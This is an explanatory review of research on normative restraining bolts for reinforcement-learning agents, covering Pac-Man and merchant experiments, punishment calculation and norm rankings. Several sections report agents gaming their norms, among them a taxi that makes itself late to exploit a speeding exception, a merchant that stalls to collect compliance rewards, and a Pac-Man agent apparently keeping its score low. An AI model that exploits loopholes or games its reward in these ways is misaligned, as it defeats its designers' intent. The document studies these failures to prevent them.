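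The method also preserved a permission in Pac-Man for one of the two deep algorithms. Neufeld and colleagues report that DQN agents ate 1.90 blue ghosts per game under the vegetarian norms, which permit eating them, and 1.85 with no norms. For PPO agents, the number fell from 1.82 without the norms to 0.73 with them. Cancelling the punishment means the agent loses no reward for the permitted act, but it still has to learn to distinguish that act from the forbidden one.

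### Separate punishments for a duty that follows a breach

The "pacifist" merchant must stay out of dangerous squares and, if bandits attack it there, must hand over its goods. Since no single formula handles this pair well, Neufeld and colleagues gave each norm its own automaton and punishment: 5 points for being in a dangerous square and 120 for being attacked there without unloading. For one step in a dangerous square, the merchant's options then lead to these totals:

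| Behaviour | Punishment |
|---|---|
| Stay out of the dangerous square | 0 |
| Enter and hand over the goods | 5 |
| Enter and fight | 125 |

These totals rank the options in the same order as the norms do. Even after the merchant has broken the first norm, handing over the goods and fighting still have different totals. In the experiment, the merchant had to cross one dangerous area but could avoid another. It handed over its goods in the first area and went around the second, even though the route through the second area offered more resources.

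The punishment for entering can be so small probably because a merchant that enters must also either surrender what it carries or lose 120 points. The larger punishment has to exceed the value of the goods, since otherwise the merchant would fight and keep them.

Without the resets, according to Neufeld and colleagues, the merchant would also have gone through the second dangerous area. After its first violation, it would have been punished whether or not it committed another, so it would have gained nothing by avoiding one.

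These tests show that an NRB can produce the right behaviour for a contrary-to-duty obligation, an exception and a deadline. However, they used only one small map, and the researchers found the punishments by trial and error. In the pacifist test, the researchers also configured the game so that the merchant had to keep moving towards the market.

That setting was necessary because punishment can also cause stalling, as it did for the merchant that circled near its home. Waiting earned it nothing, but moving on meant a punishment. *NormGym* (2026), a test environment whose norms the agent has to work out for itself, gives a more extreme case. Adding punishments for violations and collisions cut one DQN agent's task completion from 100.0 to 10.7 per cent of games, and another's from 98.3 to 16.0 per cent. The share of games in which the agent completed the task and also complied rose only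 from 6.7 to 8.0 per cent for the first and from 8.7 to 12.7 per cent for the second.

Discounting also makes later violations count for less. Neufeld and colleagues proved in 2025 that a policy that does as well as possible on every norm minimises the discounted number of violations of each. At a discount factor of 0.9, two violations ten steps from now count as 0.70, which is less than one violation now. A policy can therefore meet this standard and still commit more violations than necessary, if they come later.

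### Norm avoidance

In all the cases so far, the agent either broke a norm or neglected its task. Alcaraz found an agent that did neither and still behaved in a way the designer didn't want. The agent was a simulated taxi on a 10-by-10 grid that had to fetch a passenger and drive to a building. Speeding was forbidden, except in the evening with a passenger on board, when the taxi counted as running late. In one version of the task, the taxi lost no points for time until the passenger got in. After that, it lost 1 point per step at normal speed and half a point per step at high speed.

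The trained taxi waited until evening, picked up the passenger and then drove fast. It got the highest possible score, 140.5, with no violations. It had made itself late to use the exception, which was meant to help late taxis.

In *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*, Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025) define norm avoidance as following the formal rules of a norm while exploiting loopholes to get around its purpose. People do this too. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, dog adoptions rose around the world, partly because owners could go outside to walk their dogs. Alcaraz thinks it may be neither possible nor fair to stop people from doing this, since a rule against it would also affect people who simply want a dog. On this view, artificial agents aren't owed the same fairness, so designers can hold them to a stricter standard.

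The formal definition depends on a distinction between violating a norm and not complying with it. Alcaraz calls a norm "defeated" when an exception has switched it off. A taxi that speeds while the ban is defeated doesn't comply with the ban, but it doesn't violate it either. Such a step counts as norm avoidance unless the agent has one of two excuses:

- Something other than the agent defeated the norm, and the agent had no compliant way to reach its goal.
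- The agent defeated the norm in the course of reaching a goal by fully compliant means, and it had no compliant route that would have left the norm in force.

The wording in the thesis requires both excuses at once. This can't be the intention, because a car that drives around a fallen obstacle when there is no other way would then violate the norm, whereas the thesis counts that behavior as correct.

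Alcaraz separates norm avoidance from reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on an imperfect measure of success but does badly at what the designer wanted. The merchant that stalls to collect payments for compliance is a reward hacker, since it doesn't deliver its goods. The taxi isn't one, because it does deliver its passenger, though not in the way the designer expected. The two problems can occur separately or together, but they have a common source, because a list of exceptions is also an imperfect description of what somebody wanted.

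### Making the agent answer for the exceptions it creates

A larger punishment would not have changed the taxi's behaviour, because the taxi committed no violations. Its learning method already has the effect of an unlimited punishment, because it estimates future violations and future reward separately and puts violations first. When choosing an action, it keeps only the options with the fewest expected violations, then compares their expected rewards. This is a lexicographic order, a ranking in which no gain on a lower item can offset any loss on a higher one.

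Alcaraz's remedy is to have the agent also learn to estimate, for each norm, whether its actions will lead to the norm's defeat and whether they will lead to non-compliance. The agent counts as responsible for a defeat if another available action would have made that defeat less likely, and it keeps a record of this for the rest of the game.

These estimates need a different learning rule from ordinary Q-values. A norm can stay defeated for many steps, so adding up the signal would make a route look worse just for being longer. The agent therefore records the worst value along a route instead of the total.

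Alcaraz proposes three rankings of objectives. Lex puts minimising violations first, then minimising non-compliance with norms that the agent was responsible for defeating, then maximising reward. Lex-C adds two objectives before reward, reaching as many goals as possible and complying even with norms that somebody else defeated. Lex-O uses the same order as Lex-C but does not penalise an agent for defeating a norm while pursuing another goal by compliant means.

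The tests are six decision problems, each with a handful of states. They cover the possible combinations of three questions: whether the agent itself defeated the norm, whether a compliant route to the goal exists, and whether a second goal gives the agent a legitimate reason to trigger the exception. The table lists the methods that chose the behaviour Alcaraz considers correct. "Reward only" means an agent that maximises its reward.

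| Situation | Correct behaviour | Methods that chose it |
|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks the road, which permits a car to use the pavement; there is no detour | Use the pavement | All four |
| The same, but with a longer detour | Take the detour | Lex-C, Lex-O |
| An energy agent may buy from the national grid only if it has taken less than the best amount from a shared pool | Take the best amount and don't buy | Lex, Lex-C, Lex-O |
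| The same agent takes less because it shares energy with neighbours | Share, then buy | Lex-O |
| A tram may speed only when behind schedule, and could wait for more passengers to make itself late | Leave on time | Lex, Lex-C, Lex-O |
| The same tram is at a busy stop, where serving the extra passengers is a second goal | Wait, keep to the speed limit and shorten the next stop | Lex, Lex-C, Lex-O |

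The agent that maximised reward was right in one of the six cases, Lex in four, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all six. Where a method ranked two routes equally, Alcaraz reported the worse one, which makes the test stricter. But Alcaraz built the cases to match the factors in the definition, and their outcomes involve no chance. The results therefore show that the rankings do what their designer intended, but not how often an agent would avoid norms in a realistic task or whether it could learn the estimates there.

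Lex-O's advantage depends on Alcaraz's debatable judgement that, in the fourth case, the energy agent should share with its neighbours and then use the exception to buy. Alcaraz suggests Lex-C to anyone who disagrees. The ranking doesn't separate an agent that shares for its neighbours' sake from one that shares to be allowed to buy, since both take the same route. Whether a reason counts as legitimate depends on which outcomes the designer has labelled as goals.

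The test for responsibility is also sensitive, because an agent becomes responsible for a defeat if any other action had even a slightly better expected outcome. Two equally good actions can have exactly the same value in a small table with deterministic outcomes, but a neural network's approximate values almost always differ a little, so a deep agent could count as responsible for nearly every defeat. Alcaraz suggests a tolerance margin for environments with chance, which might help here too, but somebody has to decide how much responsibility to ignore. The remedy also doesn't cover agents that work together, each triggering the exception that another one needs.

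### Does punishing violations prevent gaming?

The original bolt was unsuitable for conditional norms because it rewarded the agent for doing nothing. Punishing violations removes that reward but doesn't prevent norm avoidance. An NRB gives the reward that cancels a punishment whenever the exception applies, even if the agent made it apply. Raising the punishment makes open violation less attractive, so the agent has more reason to look for an exception. For example, the environmentally friendly merchant could regain its permission to extract wood by throwing away the wood it carries. The game's own penalty for unloading goods away from the market discourages this, but that penalty is unrelated to the norm.

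Agents can also escape a norm without using an exception. The DQN agent that ended at least half its Pac-Man games before the *Hungry* deadline may be an example, but whether it had learned to lose early or had learned to play badly can't be determined from its average violation count. Alcaraz's definition wouldn't cover it either way, because no exception had defeated the norm. The behaviour does fit the broader description of following the rules while frustrating their purpose.

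A designer who knows about a loophole can often close it by rewriting the formula. An automaton keeps track of the past, so the exception for late taxis could exclude a taxi that had waited unnecessarily, provided the labelling function can recognise unnecessary waiting. But the designer has to find the loophole first, and it does not show up in the violation count. Alcaraz found the taxi's strategy by examining the trained agent's behaviour.

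## How large should each punishment be, and which norm gives way in a conflict?

With a single norm, a punishment only has to outweigh what the agent could gain from a violation. For the merchant in the example above, this meant more than 103.14 points. With several norms, a punishment for violating one can also lead the agent to violate another. A heavy punishment for entering dangerous squares can keep the merchant near its home, where it misses the sunset deadline, so the designer has to choose the two punishments together.

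In the 2024 tests, the researchers chose the punishments by trial and error. In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues introduced a replacement, the ordered normative restraining bolt. With this method, the designer specifies what counts as a violation and ranks the norms, and an algorithm calculates the punishments.

### One objective per norm

An ordinary NRB adds everything into one reward. The ordered version keeps the parts separate. After each step, the agent receives a list of numbers: −1 for each norm it has just violated, 0 for each of the others, and finally the task reward. It learns separate Q-values for each entry. Those for a norm estimate the discounted number of future violations, with a minus sign, and those for the task estimate future reward. The agent then picks the action with the highest total:

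Q(s, a) + r₁Q₁(s, a) + r₂Q₂(s, a) + …

Here Q is the estimate for the task, Qᵢ is the estimate for norm i, and rᵢ is the punishment for violating that norm. The optimal behaviour is the same as with a single reward. But the punishments are now weights on separate objectives, so designers can calculate them with existing methods from multi-objective reinforcement learning. Keeping the estimates separate also lets a designer switch off a norm after training.

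### From a ranking to weights

The ranking is a lexicographic order. The designer first keeps the policies with the fewest expected violations of the top norm, then keeps those among them with the fewest expected violations of the second norm, and so on down the ranking, where the task comes last.

The method builds on *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023), which gives a small example with four actions and three moral values. The third value matters most, then the first, then the second. The table lists the actions from best to worst by this ranking, with their weighted totals for two sets of weights.

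| Action | First value | Second value | Third value | Total, weights 10, 1, 100 | Total, weights 3, 1, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 8 | 843 | 47 |
| B | 1 | −2 | 8 | 808 | 33 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 2 | 253 | 26 |
| D | 5 | 4 | −1 | −46 | 15 |

Both sets of weights reproduce the ranking, but the weights in the second are much smaller. Equal weights would also put action A first, with 15 against 10 for C, but would rank the other three differently. Many weights work, so Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for the smallest, assuming that incentives are costly to the designer.

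They also proved that suitable weights exist for any ranking, provided that the problem has a finite number of states and actions. For one norm and one task, the punishment has to exceed the largest value of this ratio, taken over all states and all policies that violate the norm more than necessary:

extra task reward from violating ÷ extra violations

For the merchant that also extracts wood, the extra reward is 50γ⁴ + 100γ¹⁰ and the extra violation counts as γ⁴. With γ = 0.9, their ratio is 103.14, the same threshold as before. To add a higher-ranked norm, the proof combines the task and the first norm into a single reward, using the punishment just found, and repeats the calculation. The punishment for the higher norm must therefore outweigh anything the agent could gain on the task and the lower norm together.

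### The convex hull and the linear program

Comparing all possible policies would take far too long, but many of them can never be optimal whatever the punishments are. Suppose that an agent has only three policies:

- Careful earns nothing and never violates the norm.
- Reckless earns 100 points and violates the norm once.
- Middling earns 40 points and violates the norm half the time.

With a punishment of r, Careful's total is 0, Reckless's is 100 − r and Middling's is 40 − 0.5r. Reckless is best if r is below 100, and Careful is best if r is above 100. At exactly 100, those two tie at 0 and Middling has −10, so no punishment makes Middling the best choice.

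The convex hull is the set of policies that are best for at least one choice of weights. In this example it contains Careful and Reckless but not Middling. The proof by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues implies that the best policy under any strict ranking is in the hull, so the algorithm can ignore all other policies.

Neufeld and colleagues find the hull with convex hull value iteration, which Barrett and Narayanan published in 2008. Ordinary value iteration uses known probabilities and rewards to calculate the best achievable return from each state. The convex hull version stores a set of results for each state and action, one for every policy that could be best under some weights. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) points out that researchers often wrongly describe this as a learning method. It is a planning method, so the designer needs a model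 of the environment to calculate the merchant's punishments, even though the merchant can learn its policy without one.

The algorithm then picks the policy in the hull that is best under the ranking, and looks for the smallest punishments that make the agent prefer it. This is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software can solve:

minimise r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N

subject to: total of the chosen policy ≥ total of every other policy in the hull + ε, with every rᵢ above 0

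A policy's total is its expected task reward minus, for each norm, the punishment times the expected number of violations. The hull already provides these expectations, so only the punishments are unknown. The small margin ε prevents ties.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues minimised the chosen policy's total instead of the sum of the punishments. That doesn't work well for an NRB, because a policy that violates no norms has the same total whatever the punishments are.

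### What the theorems guarantee

Neufeld and colleagues proved that if every state offers an action that is best for all the norms, some policy minimises the violations of every norm. When norms conflict, there may be no such policy, but once the designer ranks them, there is always a policy that is best under the ranking. Their main theorem is that any policy optimal under the calculated punishments is also best under the ranking.

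The guarantee requires finite numbers of states and actions, a ranking that puts the norms in a single order (although the researchers say they could extend the method to some partial orders), and an agent that learns the optimal policy. Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a plain-language account by the researchers, states this last condition. A tabular agent gets ever closer to the optimal policy if it keeps trying every action in every state, but there is no such assurance for a neural network. The theorem also doesn't limit violations during training.

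The linear program can include a condition for every state or only for the states in which a game can start. The second option takes much less computation, and Neufeld and colleagues recommend it for environments like the merchant's, which have a single starting point. It ensures the right behaviour in every state the optimal policy can reach from the start. If something else, such as a fault, put the merchant in any other state, the punishments might be too small there.

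### The merchant's conflict

The main test was the merchant's conflict between the sunset deadline, which ranked first, and the ban on dangerous squares. Every route to the market crosses a dangerous square. The algorithm calculated a punishment of 15.5 points for missing the deadline and 57.5 points for being in a dangerous square.

After 10,000 training games, the merchant went through the first dangerous area and reached the market before sunset. It avoided the second dangerous area, although the route through it offered more resources. It therefore broke the lower-priority norm only where the higher-priority one required it.

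Surprisingly, the higher-ranked norm has the smaller punishment. This is probably because the merchant earns its income at the market and on the way there, so the task already encourages it to meet the deadline. The ban on danger works against that income, so it needs a larger punishment to have any effect.

The same thing happened in an example by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, in which a simulated car has to reach its destination without hitting pedestrians or driving over bumps. Safety ranked above comfort, and comfort above reaching the destination. Each breach of safety or comfort was worth −10 before weighting. The calculated weights were 0.55 for safety and 0.75 for comfort, so the car lost 5.5 points for hitting a pedestrian and 7.5 for driving over a bump. Someone who saw only these punishments might think the designers had ranked comfort above safety. The car nevertheless learned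 to avoid both, and its own reward fell from 10 to 6.

A higher priority may not need a much larger weight, although engineers often assume it does. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) examined this assumption for driving software that plans a new path many times per second instead of learning a policy. The study calculated suitable weights from recorded driving and compared them with a common rule of thumb that weights safety, traffic law and comfort in the ratio 100:10:1. The calculated weights were nearly equal in nine of the eleven kinds of traffic situation that could be calibrated. Where the recordings constrained the comfort weight, it had to be at least about 89, while the rule of thumb set it to 10.

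They also found that no single set of weights reproduced the strict ranking throughout a drive. A set that was valid at one sampled moment was typically invalid at the next. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the planner faces a new problem at each moment, whereas the merchant's punishments only have to work on one known map. But it suggests that punishments calculated for one situation may not enforce the same ranking in another.

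An agent can break some norms, such as a speed limit, to different degrees. Some planners penalise the square of the excess, so very small breaches incur almost no penalty. Hajieghrary and colleagues proved that, with such a penalty, no finite weight enforces the ranking exactly if the rule actually restricts the planner. An NRB avoids this problem because it subtracts a fixed amount for every violation.

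Where both methods were available, calculation gave smaller punishments than trial and error. For the "pacifist" merchant, the researchers had chosen by trial and error 5 points for being in a dangerous square and 120 for not handing over the goods when attacked. The calculated values of 2.9 and 67.7 produced the intended behaviour.

### Why the calculation becomes too expensive

Calculating the two punishments for the merchant's conflict took about 2.5 hours on one server processor core and used up to 256 GB of memory. The norms were simple and the map was small.

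The reason is the convex hull, which in the worst case contains as many policies as there are ways to assign an action to every state. This is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, or about 95 trillion for 5 actions and 20 states. Norms increase it further because the agent's state includes the state of every automaton. Two norms whose automata have three states each can multiply the number of states, and therefore the exponent, by nine. Real hulls are usually much smaller, and the algorithm can skip combinations of states that never occur.

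Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues measured how the time grows in practice. They used an artificial grid world in which each dimension has its own objective, and the agent loses points on that objective whenever it moves along that dimension. The table gives the average times for grids with sides of seven squares.

| Objectives | States | Time to compute the hull |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds |
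| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

Each extra objective multiplied the number of states by seven, but the time by about 8, then 14, then 25. Selecting the best policy and solving the linear program took a few milliseconds at most. A designer who changes only the ranking doesn't have to repeat the slow step.

Pac-Man has far too many states for any computer to calculate the hull.

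### The car that never leaves the garage

The second problem is that a strict ranking can require absurd behaviour, which a faster algorithm would not prevent. Neufeld and colleagues raised this objection to their own earlier method in 2026. Suppose a self-driving car's highest norm is to avoid collisions. However carefully it drives, there is some chance of a collision on the road and none in the garage. Under a strict ranking, no benefit from the journey can offset even a tiny increase in risk, so the car stays parked even when its owner tells it to drive.

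The ratio above gives the punishment this would take. If a trip is worth 10 points and has a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, the punishment has to exceed 10 ÷ 0.000001, or 10 million points, to keep the car at home. With any smaller punishment, the car drives, which is what most people would want. A safer car would need an even larger punishment to stay at home. A finite punishment therefore sets the rate at which the agent trades compliance with the norm for task reward, while a strict ranking rules out any such trade.

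This problem doesn't arise in the merchant's game, because the merchant can always tell which squares are dangerous and stay out of them.

An agent can also apply a ranking without punishments, as in Alcaraz's method, which compares expected violations first. This makes the garage problem worse if the agent's estimates are imprecise, because the smallest difference on the top objective settles the choice, even if it is only an error. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that a car trained this way might stand still to stay negligibly farther from other objects.

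One solution is to set a tolerance for each objective. If two actions differ by less than the tolerance on one objective, the agent treats them as equal and compares them on the next. The agent also estimates the whole range of possible returns from each action instead of only the average. In a driving simulator, this agent had fewer collisions and completed more trips than comparable agents that combined all objectives into one reward.

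The designer then has to choose tolerances instead of punishments, which may not be easier. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proved that an agent with a tolerance can learn the best policy under a strict ranking, but only if the tolerance is below a limit that generally can't be known in advance. *LPPG-RL* (2025) criticises that paper's policy-based method and a 2024 successor because their thresholds depend on the scale of the rewards and need repeated tuning. A designer who sets a tolerance large enough to get the car out of the garage is also deliberately departing from the strict ranking, so the theorem no longer describes what the designer wants.

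### Searching for punishments

In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues stopped calculating the punishments and searched for them instead. They try a set of punishments, train agents with it, observe how the agents behave, and score the result. The scoring formula expresses what the designer wants:

ζ = average score ÷ maximum score + the sum over all norms of b^w(i) × compliance with norm i

Compliance is 1 if the agent never violates the norm and 0 if it violates it as often as possible:

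compliance = (maximum violations − actual violations) ÷ maximum violations

w(i) is the rank of norm i. More important norms have higher ranks, and two norms can share a rank. The base b, which is at least 1, determines how much more each rank counts than the one below it. If b = 10 and two norms have ranks 1 and 2, the score has a weight of 1, the lower-ranked norm a weight of 10 and the higher-ranked norm a weight of 100.

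The formula is based on a 1983 result by Sherali and Soyster. If a best solution exists under a strict ranking, a weighted sum of this form selects it whenever b is large enough. Neufeld and colleagues choose a smaller b so that a large improvement on a lower-ranked norm can make up for a slightly worse result on a higher-ranked one.

The agent learns from the task rewards and the punishments, not from this formula. The search uses ζ only to choose which punishments to keep. The designer can therefore state a preference about behaviour and let the search find punishment values that produce that behaviour.

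For each norm base in Pac-Man, the researchers ran 100 trials with punishments between 50 and 5000 points. In each trial they trained five policies, tested each for 1000 games and averaged the results, using b = 10. The search algorithm selected the punishments for later trials based on earlier results.

When the only norm was a ban on eating ghosts, larger punishments led to fewer violations and lower scores, until both levelled off. The search settled on a punishment of 1637 points, about eight times the reward for eating a ghost. This may not be the smallest sufficient punishment, since all punishments on the plateau work about equally well. When the agent also had to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points, too large a punishment for eating ghosts made it miss this deadline more often.

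The researchers also tried the search on the merchant's game with a tabular agent, where they could compare the results with those of the exact method. The two methods found different punishments, but the merchant learned the same policy under both.

The search is feasible in Pac-Man but takes a lot of computation. Training one policy for 20 million steps took about five hours on a single processor core, so 500 such policies need about 2500 core-hours. Many can be trained at the same time, and none needs a model of the environment.

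The search is also not guaranteed to find the best punishments, and its results are noisy. For the HungryVegetarian norms, which require eating a ghost early and forbid eating the orange one, DQN agents did better on both norms with an alternative set of punishments than with the set the search had selected. They averaged 0.0776 missed deadlines and 0.0520 forbidden ghosts eaten per game with the alternative set, compared with 0.1725 and 0.2060 with the selected one. An average over five policies can be good by luck, and picking the best of 100 such averages makes this more likely. To account for this bias in their reported results, Neufeld and colleagues trained 20 new policies for each setting and tested each one for 10,000 games.

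The search cannot find some compromises, however long it runs, because the optimal policy for an agent that learns from punishments is always in the convex hull. The Middling policy from the earlier example is outside the hull, so no trial will find it, even if the designer would like it best.

### What a choice of b means

The published results for HungryVegetarian can show how much depends on b. Neufeld and colleagues did not publish the following calculation, which applies their formula to two of their results. It assumes that an agent can miss the deadline at most once per game and eat at most two orange ghosts, one for each power pellet. The maximum score is 1795, and the deadline has the higher rank. The formula is then

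ζ = score ÷ 1795 + b × (1 − orange ghosts ÷ 2) + b² × (1 − missed deadlines)

| | PPO | DQN, alternative punishments |
|---|---|---|
| Missed deadlines per game | 0.0483 | 0.0776 |
| Orange ghosts eaten per game | 0.3998 | 0.0520 |
| Average score | 1193.99 | 1182.01 |
| ζ at b = 3 | 11.63 | 11.88 |
| ζ at b = 10 | 103.84 | 102.64 |

The DQN agent comes out ahead at b = 3 and the PPO agent at b = 10. Subtracting one formula from the other gives the point at which they are equal:

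0.0293b² − 0.1739b + 0.0067 = 0

The only solution above 1 is b ≈ 5.9. Below this value, the DQN agent has the higher total, and above it the PPO agent does.

In 100 games, the PPO agent misses about three fewer deadlines than the DQN agent but eats about 35 more of the forbidden orange ghosts. Many people would probably prefer the DQN agent, yet the researchers' setting of b = 10 favours the PPO agent because it makes one missed deadline count as much as 20 orange ghosts. In general, a missed deadline counts as much as 2b orange ghosts, where 2 is the assumed maximum number of them per game. If a longer game allowed four, each would count half as much, even if people still thought eating one was just as bad.

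The task has very little influence at b = 10. The full 1795 points count as much as one missed deadline in 100 games.

Neufeld and colleagues examined the effect of b on the same norm base. They had recorded the score and violations for every trial, so they could find the winning punishments for any value of b without retraining. As b increased, the agents missed the deadline only slightly less often but ate many more orange ghosts, which also raised their scores because ghosts are worth points. The researchers conclude that a lower b gives better behaviour overall. This is plausible for these two norms, but it depends on a judgement about how much each one matters.

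A value of b that suits Pac-Man could be disastrous elsewhere. In the car example, suppose that avoiding collisions is the only norm, that a trip has at most one collision, and that every trip earns a full task score. Staying in the garage gives ζ = b, while driving with a collision risk of p gives 1 + b(1 − p), which is higher whenever p is below 1/b. With b = 10, a car that crashes on 9 per cent of its trips would score higher than one that stays parked. To rule out cars that crash more than once in a million trips, b would have to be a million.

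### Who should choose b?

Choosing b means deciding how many breaches of one norm are acceptable to prevent a breach of another. The Pac-Man researchers chose b themselves, which is harmless in a game. A company that did the same for a car or a care robot would be deciding on behalf of the people around the machine.

The ranking already involves such decisions. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues require that the agent's own goal never rank first, because they believe the end doesn't justify the means. The journal version of their work, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), reports that their car behaves differently when the order of the values changes. For legal norms, the law may say which rule gives way, leaving the designer no choice, but laws seldom give a number that could serve as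 b.

Priorities can be derived from people's judgements. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios for automated driving, starts with an expert ranking of groups of rules and a collection of human preferences. An algorithm swaps the priorities of two groups at a time and checks whether the new ranking agrees better with the preferences. A more cautious version swaps only neighbouring groups, which largely preserves the experts' ranking. Both versions produced rankings that agreed with people's preferences significantly better than the original did.

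A designer could estimate b in a similar way, by asking people which of two records of behaviour they prefer. The pair in the table would be a good one to ask about, because anyone who prefers the DQN agent is implicitly choosing a b below 5.9. But a single b sets the same ratio between each rank and the next, so it can't represent the view that safety is vastly more important than traffic law, and traffic law only slightly more important than comfort, unless the designer leaves gaps in the ranks.

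People will also disagree, and averaging their preferences can hide this. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that keeping objectives separate suits a society with diverse values, because it supports systems whose users can adjust the trade-offs. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues group people with similar preferences and learn a separate policy for each group. This could work well for a personal assistant but is less suitable for a car, because the pedestrian who bears the risk may not belong to the same group as the owner who chose the policy.

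Anyone with the recorded trials can recompute the winner for every b, so a developer could pick the most profitable policy first and then find a value of b that justifies it. Publishing b and the assumed maximum numbers of violations before the search begins would make this harder.

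## How well do deep agents learn the hard norms?

A method that works in a small maze can fail in a larger one. Schiehl (2023), in *Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained deep Q-networks (DQNs) to prioritise a ban on eating ghosts over the game score. In the miniature Pac-Man maze, five such agents won 95 per cent of their 5000 test games and ate six ghosts in total. In the larger maze of 20 by 11 squares, an agent of the same kind won 3 per cent of its 1000 games and ate 1188 ghosts. An ordinary DQN agent without norms ate 1080 ghosts and won 17 per cent of its games, so a large part of the difficulty was learning the game itself. With 54,000 training games instead of 9000, an ordinary agent won 68 per cent.

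The study that Neufeld and colleagues presented in Lisbon in July 2026 used a maze of intermediate size and trained its agents for up to 20 million steps. It covered all six norm bases, not just the flat ban.

### What goes into the network

Besides the inputs for the automaton states, Neufeld and colleagues gave the network 83 numbers that describe the game, including the score and the locations of the ghosts and the nearest food.

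The automata add few inputs to the network, even when there are many norms. Suppose an agent has six norms, each with a three-state automaton. A table needs a separate entry for every combination of automaton states, so it grows by a factor of up to 3⁶, or 729. A network needs only 3 × 6 = 18 more inputs. It still has to learn how its behaviour should differ between the combinations, and the extra inputs don't guarantee that it will. The Pac-Man experiments used at most three norms at once, so they provide little evidence of how well this works with many.

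In a second version, the network receives pictures of the game instead of the 83 numbers. The researchers converted each picture to greyscale, shrank it to a third of its height and width, and stacked two consecutive pictures so that the network could detect movement. Three convolutional layers turn local patterns in the pictures into features. Two more layers process these features together with the automaton states. The final layer outputs Q-values for DQN, or action probabilities and an estimate of the return for PPO.

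In this version, the automata still get their facts from the game program. The network has to find the ghosts in the picture, but it doesn't have to recognise a violation.

### The experiments

The researchers first set the punishments by hand and ran 12 trials per norm base to find how much training each needed. 2.5 million steps were enough for DQN to learn the plain ban. Agents learned the vegetarian norms better with 5 or 10 million steps. For the deadline, PPO needed 10 million steps and DQN needed 20 million.

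They then searched for punishments, using whichever algorithm had done better on that norm base. Each row of the table below is an average over 20 newly trained policies, each tested on 10,000 games. "Tuned" marks the algorithm used in the search. The other algorithm used the same punishments.

| Norm base | Algorithm | Training steps (millions) | Missed deadlines per game | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games won (%) | Average score |
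|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 20 | 0.647 | 3.712 | 84.2 | 1490 |
| None | PPO | 20 | 0.727 | 3.644 | 85.2 | 1498 |
| Vegan | DQN (tuned) | 2.5 | – | 0.009 | 93.1 | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | 5 | – | 0.005 | 89.2 | 839 |
| Vegetarian | DQN (tuned) | 10 | – | 0.053 | 89.9 | 1214 |
| Vegetarian | PPO | 20 | – | 0.024 | 87.7 | 963 |
| Hungry | DQN | 20 | 0.121 | – | 82.4 | 1438 |
| Hungry | PPO (tuned) | 10 | 0.056 | – | 83.2 | 1441 |
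| HungryVegan | DQN | 20 | 0.406 | 0.093 | 18.1 | 44 |
| HungryVegan | PPO (tuned) | 20 | 0.036 | 1.032 | 81.7 | 909 |
| HungryVegetarian | DQN (tuned) | 20 | 0.173 | 0.206 | 89.4 | 1223 |
| HungryVegetarian | PPO | 10 | 0.048 | 0.400 | 86.4 | 1194 |
| HungryVegetarian, alternative punishments | DQN (tuned) | 20 | 0.078 | 0.052 | 89.6 | 1182 |
| HungryVegetarian, alternative punishments | PPO | 10 | 0.068 | 0.343 | 86.4 | 1200 |
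| HungryPenaltyVegan | DQN | 20 | 0.119 | 0.860 | 77.4 | 856 |
| HungryPenaltyVegan | PPO (tuned) | 20 | 0.033 | 1.099 | 90.0 | 1030 |

The table's figures for the agents without norms include every ghost. About half of these were orange, and only the orange ghosts are comparable with the counts in the vegetarian rows.

### The ban and its exception

Both algorithms learned the plain ban almost perfectly. The DQN agents ate 0.24 per cent as many ghosts as they did without norms, and the PPO agents 0.13 per cent. Both also won more often. Without norms, the DQN agents earned about 742 points per game from ghosts. With the ban, their average score fell by only 621 points, and their higher win rate accounts for most of the difference. Schiehl saw the same effect with tabular agents in the miniature maze, and attributed it to the agents avoiding ghosts altogether.

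With the vegetarian norms, the PPO agents ate fewer of the forbidden orange ghosts than the DQN agents did (0.024 per game compared with 0.053), but they also ate far fewer of the permitted blue ghosts. About 3.1 per cent of all the ghosts they ate were forbidden, compared with 2.7 per cent for the DQN agents. PPO's lower count therefore comes from eating fewer ghosts of either colour, which also lowered its average score by about 250 points. Neufeld and colleagues think the choice of game features probably made it harder for PPO to tell the ghosts apart.

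### The deadline and the conflict

PPO complied better than DQN with the Hungry norm, which requires agents to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points. PPO agents failed to do this in 73 per cent of games without norms and 5.6 per cent with the Hungry norm, while DQN's failure rate fell from 65 to 12 per cent. The norm had little effect on the score because it only required agents to eat a ghost, which earns points, earlier than they otherwise would.

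The difference between the algorithms became much larger when the ban on eating ghosts was added. The deadline took priority over the ban, so the best an agent could do was eat one ghost early and no more. The PPO agents came close, averaging 1.03 ghosts and 0.04 missed deadlines per game. They ate more than one ghost in 5.6 per cent of games, and in 1.6 per cent they both ate a ghost and missed the deadline.

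The DQN agents did not learn a useful compromise. They missed the deadline in 41 per cent of games and won only 18 per cent. But their violations add up to only about 0.5 per game, so a ranking based only on violations would place them above the PPO agents.

If a ghost had caught Pac-Man in every game it didn't win, the average score would have been slightly below zero at best. The low violation count means that at least half of all games ended below 100 points, and being caught would have brought each of these below −400, too low for even the best possible scores in the other games to make up for. The actual average was 44, so at least a tenth of the games must have ended in some other way, presumably because time ran out. Pac-Man may have been wandering around to keep its score under 100, much as the merchant circled near its home.

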